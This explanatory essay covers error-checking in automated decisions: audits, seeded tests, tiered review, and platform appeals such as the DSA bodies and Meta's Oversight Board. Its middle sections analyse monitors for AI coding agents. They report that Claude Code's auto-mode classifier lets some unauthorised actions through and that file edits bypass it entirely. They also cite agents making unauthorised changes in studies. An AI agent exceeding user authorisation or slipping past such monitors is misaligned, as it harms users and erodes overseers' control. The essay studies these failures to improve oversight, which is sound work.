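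The overall improper payment rate fell from 7.66% in fiscal 2024 to 6.55% in 2025, then rose to 7.32%, or $33.96 billion, in 2026, according to Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026). CMS also cut the planned sample from 50,000 claims to 37,500 starting with the 2025 report, as AAPC, a professional body for medical coders, noted. With the same mix of claims, that would widen the margin of error by about 15%. The results also come late, since the newest claims behind the 2025 rate were 15 months old when the fiscal year ended. A fault in the payment system could therefore run for a long time before it affected the national figure.

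### Testing the reviewers

An audit is only as accurate as its reviewers. A manager can measure their accuracy by adding cases with known answers to their queues without telling them which ones. Airports do this with software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener stops the bag.

The results also help to correct the audit. Let *d* be the share of wrong decisions that auditors detect, and *a* the share of correct decisions that they mistakenly report as errors. The share of checks that end in a reported error is then

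*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *a*

If *p* is 0.1%, *d* is 80% and *a* is 1%, then 3,000 checks produce about two genuine findings and 30 false ones. The audit would report an error rate of nearly 1.1%, more than ten times the true rate. When errors are rare, false findings distort the result far more than missed errors do. A second auditor can correct this by checking only the 32 or so reported errors.

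Seeded cases also directly test for symbolic review. The bank can include payments for which it has set its software to recommend the wrong decision, then count how many of those recommendations the reviewers overturn. A reviewer who approves every recommendation will fail, so the test shows whether a low overturn rate comes from accurate recommendations or from symbolic review.

Judging individual reviewers this way takes many cases. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If 50 of the bank's 1,000 daily reviews are tests, and each replaces a real review that would have prevented a £250 loss, the tests cost £12,500 a day. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. People searching for rare targets tend to find a larger share of them when they become more common, so seeding many errors can make a team look more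 alert than it is on an ordinary day.

This method suits factual questions, such as whether a payee is a known fraudster. When a customer understands the risk and still wants to pay, there is no known right answer. The bank can mix cases that its board has already decided into reviewers' work and check whether they follow the board, but this doesn't show whether the board's policy is right.

### Finding the other cases like it

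Software applies the same rule in every case, so finding one error in a sample can lead auditors to many others. Suppose an auditor finds that the bank refused a tenant's rent payment because the software could not match her landlord's hyphenated surname. Engineers trace the fault, then search three months of records and find 4,000 refused payments to people with hyphenated names. Staff check 200 of these and conclude that the software was wrong in 190. The bank then contacts all 4,000 customers, and about 3,800 of them get a remedy.

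Engineers can search only for a cause they can describe, but machine-learned software may have refused the payment because of hundreds of weak signals. In that case, they can run a corrected version over the old payments and list every decision that changes. Both methods require the bank to have kept the information that the software used at the time. Rerunning the decisions also finds only the errors that the corrected version fixes.

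Even errors with separate causes may be linked in the records. If the customer sent her £8,000 to a scammer, the bank can look up every other payment to the same account and call people who may still trust him.

The bank should also test whether its search was too narrow. If it refused 100,000 other payments in those three months and a random sample of 300 shows no sign of the fault, the share affected is probably below about 1% by the rule of three, so up to about 1,000 people might still be missing from the list.

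Some regulators extrapolate instead of searching for every error. They apply the error rate in a sample to all of an organisation's payments and demand repayment of the estimated total. In November 2026, CMS proposed to do this to the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, whose payments depend partly on how ill their members are. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026) explains that a court had struck down an earlier version of the rule on procedural grounds. Under the new rule, insurers that could not obtain records could ask for an exception, but they could not appeal the decision.

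Extrapolation works between CMS and an insurer because both are parties to every payment, so one sum can settle them all. A regulator could likewise charge the bank for an estimated 1,000 wrong payments a day. The charge would give the bank a reason to improve its software, but nobody would know which customers to repay.

### People the sample never reaches

Even with good searches, sampling means that most victims do not have their objections considered. Defenders of audits can reasonably answer a charge of favouritism by pointing out that everyone had the same chance of selection, so the bank treated nobody worse than anyone else. But giving a customer a 0.3% chance of a review is not the same as considering her objection, even if every other customer had the same chance.

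A better defence is that sampling, unlike a right to appeal, can help people who would never complain. If the customer still believes the scammer, an auditor who calls her may be the first person to tell her that she was scammed. Customers also benefit from improvements that come from checks on other people's payments, though this helps the tenant, who pays her rent every month, much more than someone whose savings are already gone.

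Auditors' methods determine whether they hear from the people involved. Medicare's reviewers judge a claim from the provider's records, which is probably enough to decide whether a bill followed the rules. Someone checking how the bank handles conflicts between duties needs to know what the customer wanted and why. Spending 15 minutes on the phone with each of 3,000 customers would occupy 125 auditors for a day, or about four for a month. The auditors would also need a safe way to contact customers, because a woman whose partner checks her phone could be in danger if the bank called to ask about her payments to him.

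## Layers of review, with software before people

A sampling audit examines only a few thousand of the bank's million daily payments, usually after the money has gone. The bank can give every payment some scrutiny beforehand by using several layers of review, with cheap software first and people last. In this system, called tiered review, each layer settles most of the cases it receives and passes the rest to the next.

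### The arithmetic of a chain

If N is the number of decisions and two software filters pass on shares f₁ and f₂ of what they receive, the number of cases left for people is

N × f₁ × f₂

If the first filter passes on 5% of the bank's 1,000,000 payments and the second passes on 10% of those, people receive 5,000 payments a day, which takes 70 reviewers at 5 minutes per payment. Without the second filter, they would receive 50,000 and the bank would need 695 reviewers.

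Each layer also misses some of the cases that needed a person. Suppose the bank should stop 1,000 of the day's payments, each filter catches 90% of the bad payments it checks, and reviewers stop 80% of the bad payments they see.

| Layer | Payments it examines | Payments it passes on | Bad payments it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Second filter | 50,000 | 5,000 | 810 of 900 |
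| Reviewers | 5,000 | none | 648 of 810 |

The bank stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, or about 65%, of the bad payments. This assumes that the layers' errors are independent, so the second filter does as well on payments the first has flagged as on any others.

Even perfect reviewers would stop at most 81% of the bad payments, because the filters have already released 190 of them. A third filter with 90% recall would cut the reviewers' workload again, but the bank would then stop only 58% of bad payments.

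In return, the filters raise the share of bad payments among those that reviewers see. One payment in 1,000 is bad in the whole stream, compared with about one in six of those that reach a person. If the 70 reviewers picked their 5,000 payments a day at random, they would see about five bad ones.

The bank can find out where it misses bad payments by auditing what each filter releases. The first filter releases 950,000 payments, of which 100 are bad, or one in 9,500. The second releases 45,000, of which 90 are bad, or one in 500. The two filters miss about the same number, but each payment an auditor checks from the second is 19 times as likely to be bad.

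### Chains and parallel checkers

In a chain, a case reaches a person only if every layer passes it on, so any layer can end it. With parallel checkers, several programs examine the same case and any one of them can escalate it. The table gives the share of bad payments that reach a person with two checkers that would each catch 90% on their own.

| Overlap between the checkers' misses | Chain | Parallel |
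|---|---|---|
| They miss the same payments | 90% | 90% |
| Their misses are independent | 81% | 99% |
| They never miss the same payment | 80% | 100% |

A second checker running in parallel adds nothing if it misses the same cases as the first. In a chain, where the second filter sees only what the first one caught, shared misses do no extra harm because the first filter had already missed those cases.

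False alarms from parallel checkers also add up. If two checkers each flag 5% of payments and their flags are independent, together they flag 97,500 a day. The bank could send all of these to the second-layer filter from the earlier example, which would leave 9,750 for people. This would raise the share of bad payments stopped from 65% to about 71%, and the number of reviewers from 70 to 136. Stopping the 65 additional thefts each day would easily cover the cost of the extra staff if each theft were £8,000, but not if each were £50.

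Checkers are more likely to make different errors if they look at different evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied software that approves the commands of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. Most of this software reads the text of the command. But the same command to clear out old build files may delete only those files in one project and delete the source code and its history in another, because the projects' settings define the clean-up differently. Ten checkers that read only the text would all get the same harmless-looking command.

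Wu and colleagues built a checker that runs the command in a sealed container, evaluates the changes, and then either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. They tested it on tasks in which a tool did something harmful that was not apparent from the command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with their checker, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, and the checker blocked only 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. They built this benchmark themselves and ran each system once per task, but their checker also had the lowest rate of harm on other researchers' benchmark, at 6.7% compared with at least 14.8% for the other systems.

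A bank cannot rehearse a payment this way because the money leaves its control, but it can give its second checker different evidence from its first. One might check the customer's habits, and the other might count how many strangers had paid the same account that morning.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Many programmers already use a chain of this kind. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally needed its user's approval before running a command or changing a file. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a setting that hands most of these approvals to software.

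Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three layers of review. The first lets through a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as text search, along with actions that the user's own rules allow. The second lets the agent edit files inside the project, since the user can inspect those edits later. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, with an instruction to err towards blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

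Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees. The quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the quick stage missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. The second stage therefore cleared about 95% of the false alarms but also let through about 11% of the unauthorised actions that reached it, close to the 10% in the bank example. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

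Someone had to decide that sparing users needless blocks was worth letting through more dangerous actions. If 100 in every million actions were dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 81,000 needless blocks and let through about ten more dangerous actions. Anthropic doesn't publish how common dangerous actions are, so the actual trade-off is unknown.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. When the bank's customer confirms an £8,000 payment, the bank likewise has to decide how much she agreed to.

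Auto mode did much worse in an independent test that concentrated on such cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave it requests that left the user's permission unclear. Across 128 scenarios, it allowed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 never reached the classifier, because the agent made those changes by editing project files, which the previous layer allows. Anthropic has given the classifier more information since the test in April, but this cannot help it catch actions that an earlier layer has already allowed.

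Fixed rules are also a weak substitute for the classifier's judgment. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in their instruction files for Claude Code. It estimates that the product's built-in permission controls match about 16.6% of these rules, and manual checks found even that figure too high. A rule against publishing passwords, for example, depends on what a file contains, but the controls can match only things such as a file's location or a command's name.

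### Testing people against the classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans and published a comparison of it with human reviewers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through the session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran.

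The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic's counts also allow a comparison between chained and parallel review. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

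| Rule for blocking a command | Commands blocked | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| The tester alone decides | 143 | 13.6% |
| The classifier alone decides | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one can block | 943 | 89.6% |
| Both must object | 137 | 13.0% |

Adding a person in parallel would have caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If the testers had made errors independently of the classifier, they would have caught about 16. The errors of the two overlapped, so the human check added even less than its low catch rate suggests.

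The last row matters most for escalation. If the bank's reviewers performed as these testers did, the bank would stop about 11% of bad payments instead of 65%. The reviewers would probably do better, because about one in six of the payments they saw would be bad, while the testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of harmless prompts. However, the study did not test people on cases that software had already filtered.

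Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting a task. This fits the idea that people think harder about a few substantial questions than about dozens of small ones. It is weak evidence that people also catch more danger when they review plans, because most prompts are probably harmless and a user may reject a plan only because she prefers another approach.

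Another comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety software had flagged. A model graded them, and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do riskier work. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks switched off.

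Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The testers were also working outside their own projects. A developer might notice that a command would delete a month of her own work, but she would also have deadlines and many more prompts to review. The 13.6% is therefore a doubtful estimate of how developers behave at work, but the fall during long sessions and the size of the gap make it unlikely that routine prompts provide much protection.

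The result carries over least to norm conflicts. Every command in the study was dangerous by design, so the researchers could score against a known right answer, which is missing when duties conflict.

### When auto mode returns to a person

When the classifier blocks an action in auto mode, the case does not normally go to a person. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions by hand. If it is running with no one at the screen, it stops instead.

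This trigger responds to repeated blocks. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 reviewed actions, and three independent errors in a row would be extremely rare. A fallback therefore usually means that the agent keeps trying something the classifier forbids, or that the user's task requires a forbidden action. Either is a good reason to involve the user. But if the classifier wrongly allows a single irreversible action, the block count does not rise and the user is not asked about it.

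Manual approval is also a weak fallback if people approve 97% of prompts. Unlike the testers, the person now knows something has gone wrong, which helps, but the prompts look the same. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

In an update on 22 October 2026, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It noted that its data came only from Claude Code, so the comparison with the testers is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles other kinds of work. By 12 November, auto mode was also the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

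### Tiers of medical agents

A programmer usually knows what a command is meant to do, but many escalated cases need expertise that the first reviewer lacks. Hospitals deal with this by passing difficult cases from nurses to physicians to specialists. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) imitated this arrangement with language models. One agent reads a case and picks the roles needed to review it, such as a pharmacist or an ethicist. Another assigns those roles to three tiers, with at most three agents in the first tier, two in the second and one in the third.

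Each agent rates the risk from low to critical, states its confidence in that rating, gives its reasoning and recommends whether to escalate. The agents in a tier check the case in parallel, and one recommendation to escalate is enough to propose it to the next tier. Agents in the higher tier can refuse the case. They accepted 85% of proposals from the first tier and about 70% from the second. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the decision.

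Kim and colleagues tested the system on five medical safety benchmarks and report that it beat single models and other groups of agents on four. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave appropriate answers to 64.6% of difficult medical prompts, compared with 60.6% for the next-best method. On decisions about which patients to treat first, it scored 62.0%, compared with 57.1%.

They also found that removing the agents in the first tier did the most damage, and that placing the strongest models there worked almost as well as using them everywhere. Both findings fit the arithmetic of a chain, since cases the first layer drops never reach the later ones. But the paper describes lower scores on the benchmark used in the removal test as safer, then treats higher scores as better in its results, so the arithmetic is the firmer reason to put the best reviewer first.

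The extra agents add little expense but make review slower. With a cheaper model, each case cost about 0.13 US cents and took about 19 seconds, compared with under 4 seconds for a single model. The bank could review the 50,000 payments that pass its first filter for about $65 a day, but 19 seconds is nearly twice the limit for an instant payment in euros, so it would have to hold those payments during the review.

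The system could also ask for a human clinician. Kim and colleagues found that it did so when its agents were more confident, a result they call counterintuitive. The agents had rated most of the cases with confidence above 0.90 as high or critical risk. The score measures confidence in the risk rating, so an agent that is sure a patient is in danger will report high confidence and also request a doctor. The trigger was therefore closer to one based on stakes than to a confidence threshold within a single layer.

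Six doctors then worked through 20 triage cases and reviewed the system's decisions. The system chose the right answer in 8 cases (40%) on its own and in 12 (60%) after the doctors' feedback, which did not make any right answers wrong. The doctors alone averaged 51.8%. Four corrections in 20 cases could easily be luck, but the result suggests that a person and a tiered system can correct each other.

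The doctors agreed moderately on how necessary human oversight was in each case, but hardly at all on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks. Triage may be so hard to judge partly because the benchmark counts an answer as right if it matches a chosen ethical attribute, such as fairness or a preference for saving the most people. If the study with doctors used the same scoring, some of their errors were really disagreements about values.

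### What the filters decide

At some companies, tiered review already sends people only a tiny share of cases. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that software had monitored tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents and that about 1,000 of them, at most one in 20,000, went to human reviewers.

On a favourable view, the filters make human review worth having. Nobody could read tens of millions of sessions, but 1,000 sessions at 15 minutes each take only 250 hours. Reviewers can read each one carefully, and they see far more real problems per hour than they would in a random sample. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% shows what happens without filters.

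The volumes alone don't show whether the right 1,000 sessions reached people. If one session in 10,000 needed a person, at least 2,000 did, and a reviewer who read 1,000 could have seen at most half of them. Without an audit of the sessions the software released, a low escalation rate could equally mean that the agents behaved well or that the filter was poor.

A less favourable view is that the filter now makes the decisions. In the bank's chain, software alone closes 995,000 payments a day, and its designers' choices determine which other 5,000 are flagged. Anthropic's classifier comes with more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources, or bypass other people's review. If a user asked the agent to hide a cancellation fee on a shop's website, the model might object, but the permission layers would not flag the change, because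 they allow edits to project files without consulting the classifier.

The designers' definitions also affect how well a filter appears to work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found that AI agents made unauthorised changes at a rate of 15.2% under its default policy and 7.6% when it counted only changes visible to outsiders. The models ranked in roughly the same order under both policies. The reviewer's design also matters. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), four designs of software reviewer got 0, 11, 22 and 34 of 40 sets of permission scenarios fully right.

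Defenders of filters can answer that manual approval did not express anyone's values better. Users who approve 97% of prompts, and tire as they go, are not weighing each one. A written rule is also a human decision, and outsiders can read and criticise it. Users and companies can change much of Anthropic's policy, including which services the classifier trusts, what it blocks and what it exempts. A company that keeps the defaults still accepts someone else's judgment, but it can find out what that judgment is.

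This answer is convincing where people agree on the harm and the designers have foreseen it, as with deleted data or stolen savings. The filter then has to find such cases, and the bank can measure how well it finds them. The answer is much weaker for conflicts the designers never considered, because no rule describes them and the people who would disagree never see the case. If the bank's engineers treat a customer's confirmation as proof of consent, they have settled the question of her autonomy for every payment at once.

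The bank's board or a regulator can limit this by requiring payments that set off a stakes trigger to skip the filters and go straight to a person. Reviewing 500 such payments a day would take seven more people. Customers could also contest the software's decisions, but a separate set of human reviewers, the appeal bodies, would handle those cases after the decision.

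## Appeals and precedents on large online platforms

In an appeals system, the people affected by decisions choose which ones get a second look. Online platforms run some of the largest appeals systems in the world, partly because EU law requires them to. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user why. The user can complain to the platform and can also take the dispute to an outside body. Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads can then appeal to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta, their owner, created and funds.

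A case can pass through most levels of this appeals process without human review. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) describes a video altered to ridicule a Muslim activist who had spoken on television about menstrual health. Meta automatically closed both a report about the video and the appeal that followed. In September 2026 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to take the video down.

### Complaints to the platform

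Platforms must file each explanation they give users in a public register. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3,804,771,378 explanations for the 180 days to early September 2026, or about 21 million a day from 367 platforms. These platforms include online shops as well as social networks, and unsafe or prohibited products are among the most common grounds cited.

The platforms labelled 43% of these decisions as fully automated, but the labels are unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million statements that eight social networks filed in the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none as fully automated, although Meta's own reports for the same months describe extensive automated moderation. X marked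 nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, yet it made practically all of them on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

Appeals fit within review capacity because few users contest these decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. That is about 226,000 appeals a day. At five minutes each, they would occupy some 3,100 reviewers across the industry, while Facebook alone had about 15,000 in 2023. If users contested all 21 million decisions that platforms now record each day, reviewing them at the same rate would take about 290,000 reviewers.

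EU law forbids platforms to decide these complaints by automated means alone, but a human reviewer also needs the user's reasons and evidence. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or attach evidence, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports. Meta promised to fix this, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made the promise legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files.

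### Why reversals do not give the error rate

The 30% reversal rate covers only contested decisions, so it doesn't show how often platforms are wrong overall. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users contest 10,000 of the removals, and the platform rightly reverses 3,000. Both a careful platform and a careless one could produce those figures, because the 990,000 uncontested removals could contain few errors or many.

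| | Careful platform | Careless platform |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 20,000 (2%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Wrong removals that users contest | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Correct removals that users contest | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Reversal rate on appeal | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong removals that nobody contests | 17,000 | 197,000 |

The platforms differ only in how often wronged users appeal, which is 15% of the time on the careful platform and 1.5% on the careless one. The reversals show only that at least 0.3% of the removals were wrong. Telling the two platforms apart would require checking a random sample of all removals.

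Some platforms publish their own error figures. Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 for its automated moderation in the EU in the second half of 2025, which means that 4% of what the software acted on had broken no rule. If that rate held for all of the roughly 184 million actions that Facebook took on its own initiative under its terms of service in those months, about 7 million were mistakes. Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram worldwide in one quarter of 2025. That percentage is a share of everything people posted, which came to hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

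These are the companies' own measurements, and some are hard to believe. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' videos and comments and 0.9996 for advertisements. Facebook reported 0.52, so if that is right, its software misses about half of the violating posts. Nobody gets a statement of reasons about a post the software missed, so a person can contest the platform's inaction only after finding and reporting the post.

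### Who never appeals

Appeals come disproportionately from people who know the system and have time for it. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* shows that 33% of the cases submitted that year came from the United States and Canada. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 3%, and Central and South Asia for 7%, although India has more Facebook users than any other country. The Board's figures do not show how many wrong decisions users in each region faced, but the errors were probably not spread in the same proportions.

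Some people have little reason to appeal by the time they can. A shopkeeper whose advertisement for a weekend sale is removed on Friday gains little from winning an appeal on Tuesday. Someone whose face a stranger has put into a fake video may not appeal because they do not use the platform. A spammer who has lost one of a thousand accounts will probably open another instead of appealing, so the uncontested decisions also include many that were obviously right.

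Organised groups can make up for some of the people who do not complain. digiQ, a Slovak association, has disputed posts attacking Roma people, migrants and others, most of them in Slovak, that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. The people insulted did not have to find each post and complain about it. But such groups also shift the statistics, because they choose which posts to dispute and get better at choosing.

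### Outside dispute bodies

digiQ took its cases to Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies that the DSA allows to settle disputes between users and platforms. It charges users nothing and judges whether a platform followed its own rules. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, and 12,400 of them fell within its remit and came with enough information.

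It disagreed with the platform in 1,714 (59%) of the 2,907 cases whose content it could review. Three civil-society organisations, including digiQ, supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the rate in those was 68%. Without them, the rate would be roughly 54%. The rate also varies with what the user wanted.

| Complaint | Eligible disputes | Content reviewed | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
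| Account suspended | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Own content removed | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Harmful content left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

People who lost a whole account had the most at stake and were the least likely to get a review. To judge a suspension, the Appeals Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, and in most of these cases the platforms did not send it. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes about suspended accounts. If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Appeals Centre can issue a default decision for the user, and it did so 7,378 times. Users won 88% of all decisions if defaults count as wins, but nobody had examined whether the users in the default cases were right.

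Even when a user wins, the platform does not have to comply, because the decisions are not binding. Some platforms comply anyway. A Czech photographer who had blurred an artistic nude to meet Meta's rules disputed its removal in December 2025, and Meta restored it in March 2026. RTÉ reported that up to August 2025 Meta had implemented around half of the decisions to which it responded. But of the more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases, the Appeals Centre knew of only a handful that any platform had carried out.

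### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. In 31 of the 65, Meta reversed its original decision after the Board picked the case, and the Board published a short analysis of the mistake. Another 32 were full reviews, and two were urgent rulings on the violence that followed Venezuela's election.

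The Board's 65 decisions can correct only a negligible share of individual errors, so its influence depends on how they affect other cases. Its ruling on a post binds Meta, and the Board's charter also requires Meta to consider applying the ruling to identical posts in a similar context where technically feasible. The Board also makes recommendations about Meta's rules, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but does not have to adopt.

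A recommendation that Meta adopts can affect millions of people. The Board's first opinion on Meta's policies, published in 2022, led the company to let users avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing a short educational exercise, an option it launched at the start of 2025. In three months, nearly 3 million people began the exercise, more than any appeals body could have heard one by one, and more than 80% finished it.

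### The ban on "shaheed"

The clearest example of a precedent for a conflict between duties concerns the Arabic word "shaheed", which is usually, though loosely, translated as "martyr". Meta used to remove posts that applied the word to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it assumed the word always praised them. According to the Board, "shaheed" led to more removals than any other word. The rule protected people from posts glorifying terrorists, but it also removed posts that used the word in other ways, such as to report a death.

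Meta asked the Board for advice on the rule in early 2023. In its 2024 opinion, the Board recommended allowing the word unless the post also contained signals of violence or praised the person or an organisation on the list. Meta changed the rule later that year, ending the blanket ban.

The Board's data staff then looked for an effect in 31,498 posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views, some from March to August 2024 and the rest from October 2024 to April 2025. The number of these posts per day was 19.5% higher after the change, a rise from about 72 to about 86 if the sample covers every day of both periods.

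Such a rise would be expected if Meta had stopped removing legitimate posts, but the comparison cannot show that it did. The later period included Israel's war with Hezbollah in Lebanon and the fall of the Assad government in Syria, which gave Arabic speakers more deaths to write about. A comparison with a similar word that the rule had never covered would have helped. The sample also excludes posts with fewer views, which make up most users' posts, and the Board did not report whether more posts praising violence stayed up. In 2025 the digital-rights group SMEX still complained of Meta's "persistent over-moderation of Arabic content" in a comment on two removed posts about Syria.

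The new rule is also harder to apply, because software can easily find a word, but judging whether a sentence praises a dead man requires some understanding of context. The Board decided how much weight to give free expression across a very large number of posts, and Meta's software and moderators still have to determine which posts contain praise.

Precedents could work the same way at the bank. Its board could rule that when a customer understands that she is probably paying a scammer and still wants to pay, the bank will release the money after a day's wait. If 20 such cases arise each day and the directors spend a total of 100 hours on the ruling, that works out to less than a minute per case over the first year. Reviewers would no longer have to decide what the bank owes each customer, but they would still have to phone her to find out whether she understands.

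### How courts bind the cases they do not hear

Courts have long worked this way. The US Supreme Court receives some 4,000 petitions a year and hears argument in 60 or 70 of them. It reverses the lower court in about two-thirds of the cases it hears, but that rate doesn't show how often lower courts are wrong overall, because the justices choose cases that look doubtful or that have divided other judges. They leave most errors uncorrected and take cases that raise questions other courts need answered.

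The Oversight Board is far more selective than the Supreme Court, which accepts roughly one petition in 60. But a low acceptance rate matters less than whether the rulings determine how later cases are decided at lower levels. Lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's reasoning as well as its verdict. A judge with a new case decides whether it resembles the old one in the respects that mattered, and explains why. If she gets it wrong, the losing side can cite the precedent on appeal.

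On a platform, policy staff turn a ruling into an instruction to moderators or a change to software. This can be faster and more uniform than the way courts apply precedent, since software can apply a new rule to every post from the same moment. But a classifier does not explain why a case falls inside or outside a precedent, so a user has little reasoning to dispute.

The Board is also less independent than a court. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that Meta had considered abandoning the Board before giving it another $13 million, enough to run it until at least 2028. Governments also fund courts that rule against them, but they normally cannot close a court for being inconvenient.

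### Recommendations that Meta declined or changed

Meta counts its compliance generously. It says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. The Board's stricter tally, as of August 2025, follows.

| Status according to the Board | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
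| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta reports that it has done it or already did, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after a feasibility assessment | 46 |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

The Board could confirm full implementation of fewer than one in five of its recommendations, while Meta had refused, dropped or recast nearly a quarter. Recommendations without confirmed full implementation could still have an effect. Meta changed its rule on "shaheed" and, after another recommendation, started labelling AI-generated images and videos. But Meta decides which recommendations to adopt.

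Meta and the Board can also differ on what counts as completing a recommendation. When Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track how posts spread, the Board asked it to give former CrowdTangle users access to the replacement within three weeks of applying. The Board would consider this done when Meta supplied a list showing that at least 75% of them had received access in that time. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy, described improvements to the application process and marked the recommendation complete. The Board had also asked Meta to report how many requests it received from each government to review health misinformation during emergencies, and how many it granted. Meta pointed to its existing reports and case studies and closed that recommendation as well.

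Regulators can require changes to appeals that Meta's Oversight Board can only recommend. Meta had already let users add context when appealing the removal of a post for hate speech, after the Board recommended it. The European Commission's binding commitments go further by providing a text box for complaints in general, but they apply only in the EU.

### Slow rulings and unlike cases

Most posts attract nearly all of their readers within days, and appeals take much longer. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision. In March 2026 Vigilia Tech, a non-profit, disputed Meta's decisions on hundreds of racist Instagram posts about a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The Appeals Centre overturned Meta's decision in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, and several of the posts were still online. Even if Meta had complied promptly, most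 fans would already have seen the abuse.

Changes to the rules take even longer. After its 2021 ruling on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, the Board asked the company to publish figures on the accounts it restricts, by region and country. Meta called this complete in the second half of 2025, citing reports covering the EU. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, says in Legit.ng's *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in 5 years of work* that effective oversight would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster" and able to change how Meta's platforms work. However, the Board's contribution on "shaheed" was valuable because it came from a detailed study of how people use the word, which an expedited ruling would have had to skip.

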